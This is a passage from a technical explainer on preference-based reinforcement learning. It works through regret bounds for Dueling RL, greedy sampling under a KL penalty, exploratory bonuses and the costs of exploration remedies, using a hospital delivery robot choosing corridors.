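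If the designers had twice as many comparisons in the same proportions, the standard error would be 1.8 and C would drop out. The advantage of A over B would be 0.71 with a standard error of 0.39, so B would stay and the robot would then run A against B. In the stalled example, this rule would also keep sending the robot down both corridors until the answers showed which was better.

### Regret when the dynamics are known

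Pacchiano and colleagues define the regret of a round as the average loss of its two policies compared with the best policy. They prove that, with high probability, the total over K rounds is at most

(4κb + 2a)√(2Kd ln(1 + KL/(κd))), where a = 20LB√(d ln(K(1 + 2K)/δ)).

The quantity b is the same one used in the confidence set after K comparisons, and a accounts for judging policies by single trajectories. The regret is of order κd√K, ignoring logarithms and the limits L and B. The numbers of states and actions don't appear in this expression, although long trajectories can make L large and κ enormous.

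The square root comes from four steps:

1. If the true weights are in the confidence set, the best policy is never discarded.
2. Each of the two chosen policies could still be best, so its fitted disadvantage is no larger than its allowance. The loss in a round is therefore at most 2g times the uncertainty √(v′V⁻¹v) of the chosen pair, which is the largest among the remaining policies.
3. Comparing a pair reduces the uncertainty in its direction. The sum of the squared uncertainties over all rounds is at most about 2d ln K.
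4. If K numbers have squares that sum to Q, the numbers themselves sum to at most √(KQ). The total uncertainty is therefore at most about √(2Kd ln K), and multiplying by 2g gives the regret.

With one feature and v = 1 every time, the uncertainty after t rounds is about 1/√t. Over K rounds, the squared uncertainties, 1/t, add up to roughly ln K, and the uncertainties themselves add up to roughly 2√K. With d features, the sum of the uncertainties grows like √(dK), and multiplying by the radius of the confidence set, which grows like √d, gives d√K.

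With regret of this order, the average loss per round halves when the number of rounds quadruples. If the designers choose one of the tested policies at random at the end, its expected loss is the regret divided by K. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the last policy is good, or that every entry of w is right, since a weight that never affects the choice between good policies can remain unknown.

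Pacchiano and colleagues note that their regret bound's growth with d and K is nearly the best possible, given known lower bounds for linear bandits. But the constants are so large that, with two features, L = 1, B = 2 and δ = 0.05, the bound exceeds the largest possible total loss until about three million rounds.

### Regret when the robot must learn the dynamics

If the transition probabilities are unknown, the algorithm estimates them from the rollouts and counts visits to each combination of state and action. It adds a bonus for rarely visited combinations, which shrinks as one over the square root of the number of visits. The bonuses make it harder to rule out a policy, and they favour policies that visit unfamiliar combinations when the algorithm chooses a pair of policies.

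Ignoring logarithms and constants, the regret is at most of order

κd√K + T²√(MAdK) + T^1.5 × M√(AdK),

where T is the number of steps per run, M the number of states and A the number of actions. (The abstract gives a smaller expression without κ that doesn't match this theorem.) For a robot with 1,000 locations, four actions, two features and 100 steps per run, the last two terms are about 900,000√K and 2.8 million√K, while the first is 2κ√K. In this bound, learning how the building works costs far more than learning two weights, unless κ is also huge. A robot that can learn its dynamics without a labeller, in simulation or from ordinary driving, could avoid much of that cost.

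### Where the assumptions fail

The guarantee depends on conditions that a real project rarely meets:

- **A fixed labeller who follows the linear model.** If the model is wrong, the confidence set can shrink around the best-fitting weights and exclude the best policy. The algorithm would then discard that policy for good reasons under the model.
- **Known limits on w and Phi.** The designers need these to calculate κ and the radius. A norm bound that is too small invalidates the set, and a generous one makes it so wide that almost every policy survives.
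- **A finite, revisited set of states and actions.** The version for unknown dynamics counts visits, which is useless if the robot's camera never records the same image twice.
- **An exact search over all policies.** Steps 3 and 4 compare every policy with every other, including policies that depend on the whole history of the run. Pacchiano and colleagues give no practical way to do this and report no experiments.
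- **Permission to try anything plausible.** A policy that could still be best could also drive too close to patients.

Later work makes some of these steps easier. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) reuses several of Pacchiano and colleagues' lemmas, which hold for any exploration policies. Its algorithm can therefore compare the current best policy with a reference policy when the pair's uncertainty meets a certain condition. The algorithm in *Learning Kernel-Based MDPs from Episodic Preferential Feedback* (2026) explores by adding random noise to its estimates. The noise makes the estimates optimistic in about one in six episodes, which is enough for a regret bound, though the bound still contains κ.

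### When kappa stops mattering

The factor κ in κd√K makes comparisons look far less useful than numerical rewards. In September 2026, Ben Yahmed, Abeille and Calauzènes (2026), in *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits*, showed that this is mostly an effect of the earlier algorithms and proofs. For linear rewards, their algorithm has regret of order

d√K + κd³,

ignoring logarithms. The nonlinearity constant now multiplies a term that barely grows with the number of rounds. The first term matches a known lower bound, so no algorithm can improve its growth with d and K.

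In each round, the algorithm chooses the pair that maximises the sum of the two items' fitted rewards and the greatest disagreement among plausible reward functions about how much the items' rewards differ. The fitted rewards favour good items, and the disagreement term prevents the algorithm from comparing an item with itself.

The constant κ matters for lopsided comparisons, in which one item is much better than the other. The worse item is then also far below the best one, so an algorithm that keeps making such comparisons has high regret. As learning succeeds, both items approach the best one, so their rewards become similar and p(1 − p) approaches its maximum of 0.25. Li, Qian and colleagues had expected √κ to remain whenever loss is a difference in reward. Ben Yahmed and colleagues measure loss this way, but their learner chooses which items to compare, so it can move away from lopsided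 pairs.

The constant κ still matters for many rounds. With κ = 150 and two features, κd³ is 1,200, and d√K doesn't reach that until 360,000 rounds. The new bound falls below κd√K after roughly d⁴ rounds, or 16 here. These figures are rough because they leave out other constants and logarithms. In simulations with ten features, 30 items and 2,000 rounds, the algorithm had lower regret than three earlier methods for linear rewards.

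The result covers items that the learner can choose directly. If the robot's world is deterministic and every run starts in the same place, each deterministic policy produces one trajectory, so the result should apply with policies as the items. In a hospital full of moving people, a policy produces many different trajectories, and some comparisons between them will be lopsided even when both policies are good. Nobody has shown that κ drops out of the main term in that case.

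### Greedy sampling under a KL penalty

Optimism scores each option by the highest value consistent with the uncertainty, so the learner tries options that might be good. Pessimism, which suits fixed data, does the reverse. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* shows that a learner doesn't need optimism if its objective includes a KL penalty for moving away from a reference policy. In each round, the current policy produces one response and the reference policy produces the other. The learner then refits the reward by maximum likelihood and switches to the policy that maximizes the fitted reward minus the penalty.

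For rewards between 0 and 1 and a penalty of β times the KL divergence, regret grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of rounds instead of its square root, for two reasons. The penalty keeps every response's probability within a factor of e^(1/β) of its probability under the reference policy, so the learner keeps producing every response that the reference policy produces. The best penalised policy also changes smoothly with the reward, so a small error in the reward causes a loss proportional to the error squared. The proof can therefore end after adding up the squared uncertainties, as in the third step for Dueling RL.

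The regret bound contains the factor e^(1/β), which is 2.7 when β = 1 and 22,000 when β = 0.1. Regret is measured against the best policy under the penalty, which may be far from the best policy without it. The paper's simulations used five-dimensional linear models, six actions and β = 1. Greedy sampling did about as well as optimism, with slightly higher regret, but e^(1/β) is small at that value of β.

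Kang (2026) obtains a stronger result in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* by judging only the response that the fitted reward ranks highest. The total expected loss then stays below a constant, however long the loop runs. With a fixed dataset from the reference policy, the expected loss falls exponentially with the number of comparisons.

Kang's result requires the best response to beat every other by some fixed margin, under every reward the learner considers possible. An ordinary linear fit doesn't satisfy that condition. If some weights favour the busy corridor and others the quiet one, moving gradually from the first to the second passes through weights where the two tie. To meet the condition, the designers would have to exclude all weights near a tie before they started. The result helps explain why greedy methods can find the best response quickly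 when it is clearly best, but it doesn't rule out a stall between two similar routes.

### The case for exploratory bonuses

In *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF*, Li, Oh and Li (2025) are much less confident about relying on the policy's own randomness. If the best response has a low probability, the policy may never produce it and can remain near a local optimum. They cite a result that the number of samples needed without deliberate exploration can grow exponentially in 1/β.

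That is compatible with the greedy guarantee, which contains the same kind of exponential factor. In the corridor example, suppose the reference policy takes each corridor half the time and the fit wrongly favours the busy one by 0.69. The trained policy takes the quiet corridor a third of the time with β = 1, but only about once in 1,000 runs with β = 0.1. Drawing one run of each pair from the reference policy would solve this, because half the pairs would contain both corridors. It wouldn't help much if the reference policy almost never took the quiet corridor.

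Li, Oh and Li also prove that a popular form of exploratory bonus doesn't work under a KL penalty. The bonus makes the reward fit favour rewards under which some policy could score highly. Once the reward is written in terms of the policy it produces, the bonus becomes a constant, so fitting with or without it leads to the same policies. Under several related penalties, the bonus instead pushes the policy towards responses that the reference policy already gives often.

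Their replacement bonus gives more encouragement to responses that are rare under the reference policy. In tests on language models, it generally outperformed the same training without a bonus, and the models produced more of those rare responses. The method uses rarity as a substitute for uncertainty because measuring uncertainty directly takes too much computation in a large model, but a rare response isn't necessarily an uncertain one. With a handful of features, the designers can calculate the standard error of any predicted gap, so they have little reason to use rarity instead.

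For the robot, greedy sampling is reasonable if β is fairly large and the reference policy already uses every route worth considering. Otherwise the designers need to add deliberate exploration.

### What the remedies cost

In the corridor example, the true gap would be two standard errors from zero after about 20 comparisons of a busy run with a quiet one. The remedies differ in how quickly they supply such pairs and in how much reward the robot loses by continuing to explore. In the table, the reference policy takes each corridor half the time.

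| Remedy | Pairs with both corridors while the fit is wrong | Average loss per training run once the fit is right |
|---|---|---|
| None, greedy policy | 0% | 0 |
| Random corridor in one run out of ten | 10% | 0.05 |
| KL penalty, β = 1, both runs from the current policy | 44% | 0.27 |
| KL penalty, β = 0.1, both runs from the current policy | 0.2% | almost 0 |
| Greedy policy against the reference policy | 50% | 0.25 |
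| New runs against stored runs from the quiet corridor | 100% | 0 |
| Dueling RL, until one corridor is ruled out | 100% | 0 |

Collecting 20 useful pairs would take about 10,000 comparisons with the weak KL penalty and 20 with Dueling RL. Dueling RL would incur about 10 units of regret in total, because one of the two runs in each round takes the worse corridor. Using the theoretical confidence set instead of two standard errors would take far more comparisons.

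Using stored runs is the easiest remedy here because it requires only labels and no new driving. It works only if the stored runs include the missing behaviour and the labeller can still judge the old recordings fairly. If the robot has never used the quiet corridor, someone has to send it there or simulate the trip.

A sensible routine is to calculate, after every fit, the standard error of the gap between the current route and each serious alternative. If an alternative could still be better, the designers can compare it with the current route, using stored runs where possible. This is a small version of Dueling RL without its guarantee. It depends on someone having listed the alternatives, so the designers should also keep some random exploration in simulation in case the list is incomplete.

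### Guarantees without a fitted reward

Some methods avoid fitting w. In *Sign-SZPO* (Reinforcement Learning Journal, 2026), Zhang and Ying change the policy's parameters slightly in a random direction and compare batches of trajectories from the old and new policies. They move the parameters in that direction if most answers favour the new policy, and in the opposite direction otherwise. The preference curve can be unknown, as long as it is smooth, increasing and symmetric.

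The guarantee is correspondingly weaker. The policy approaches a stationary point, where small changes to its parameters barely affect its value, up to an error that shrinks as the batches grow. A robot that almost always takes the busy corridor can be at such a point, because a small change to its parameters barely alters how often it tries the quiet one. Dueling RL's regret bound compares the robot with the best policy overall, but the bound holds only if the linear model is right and the robot keeps trying every policy that could still be best.
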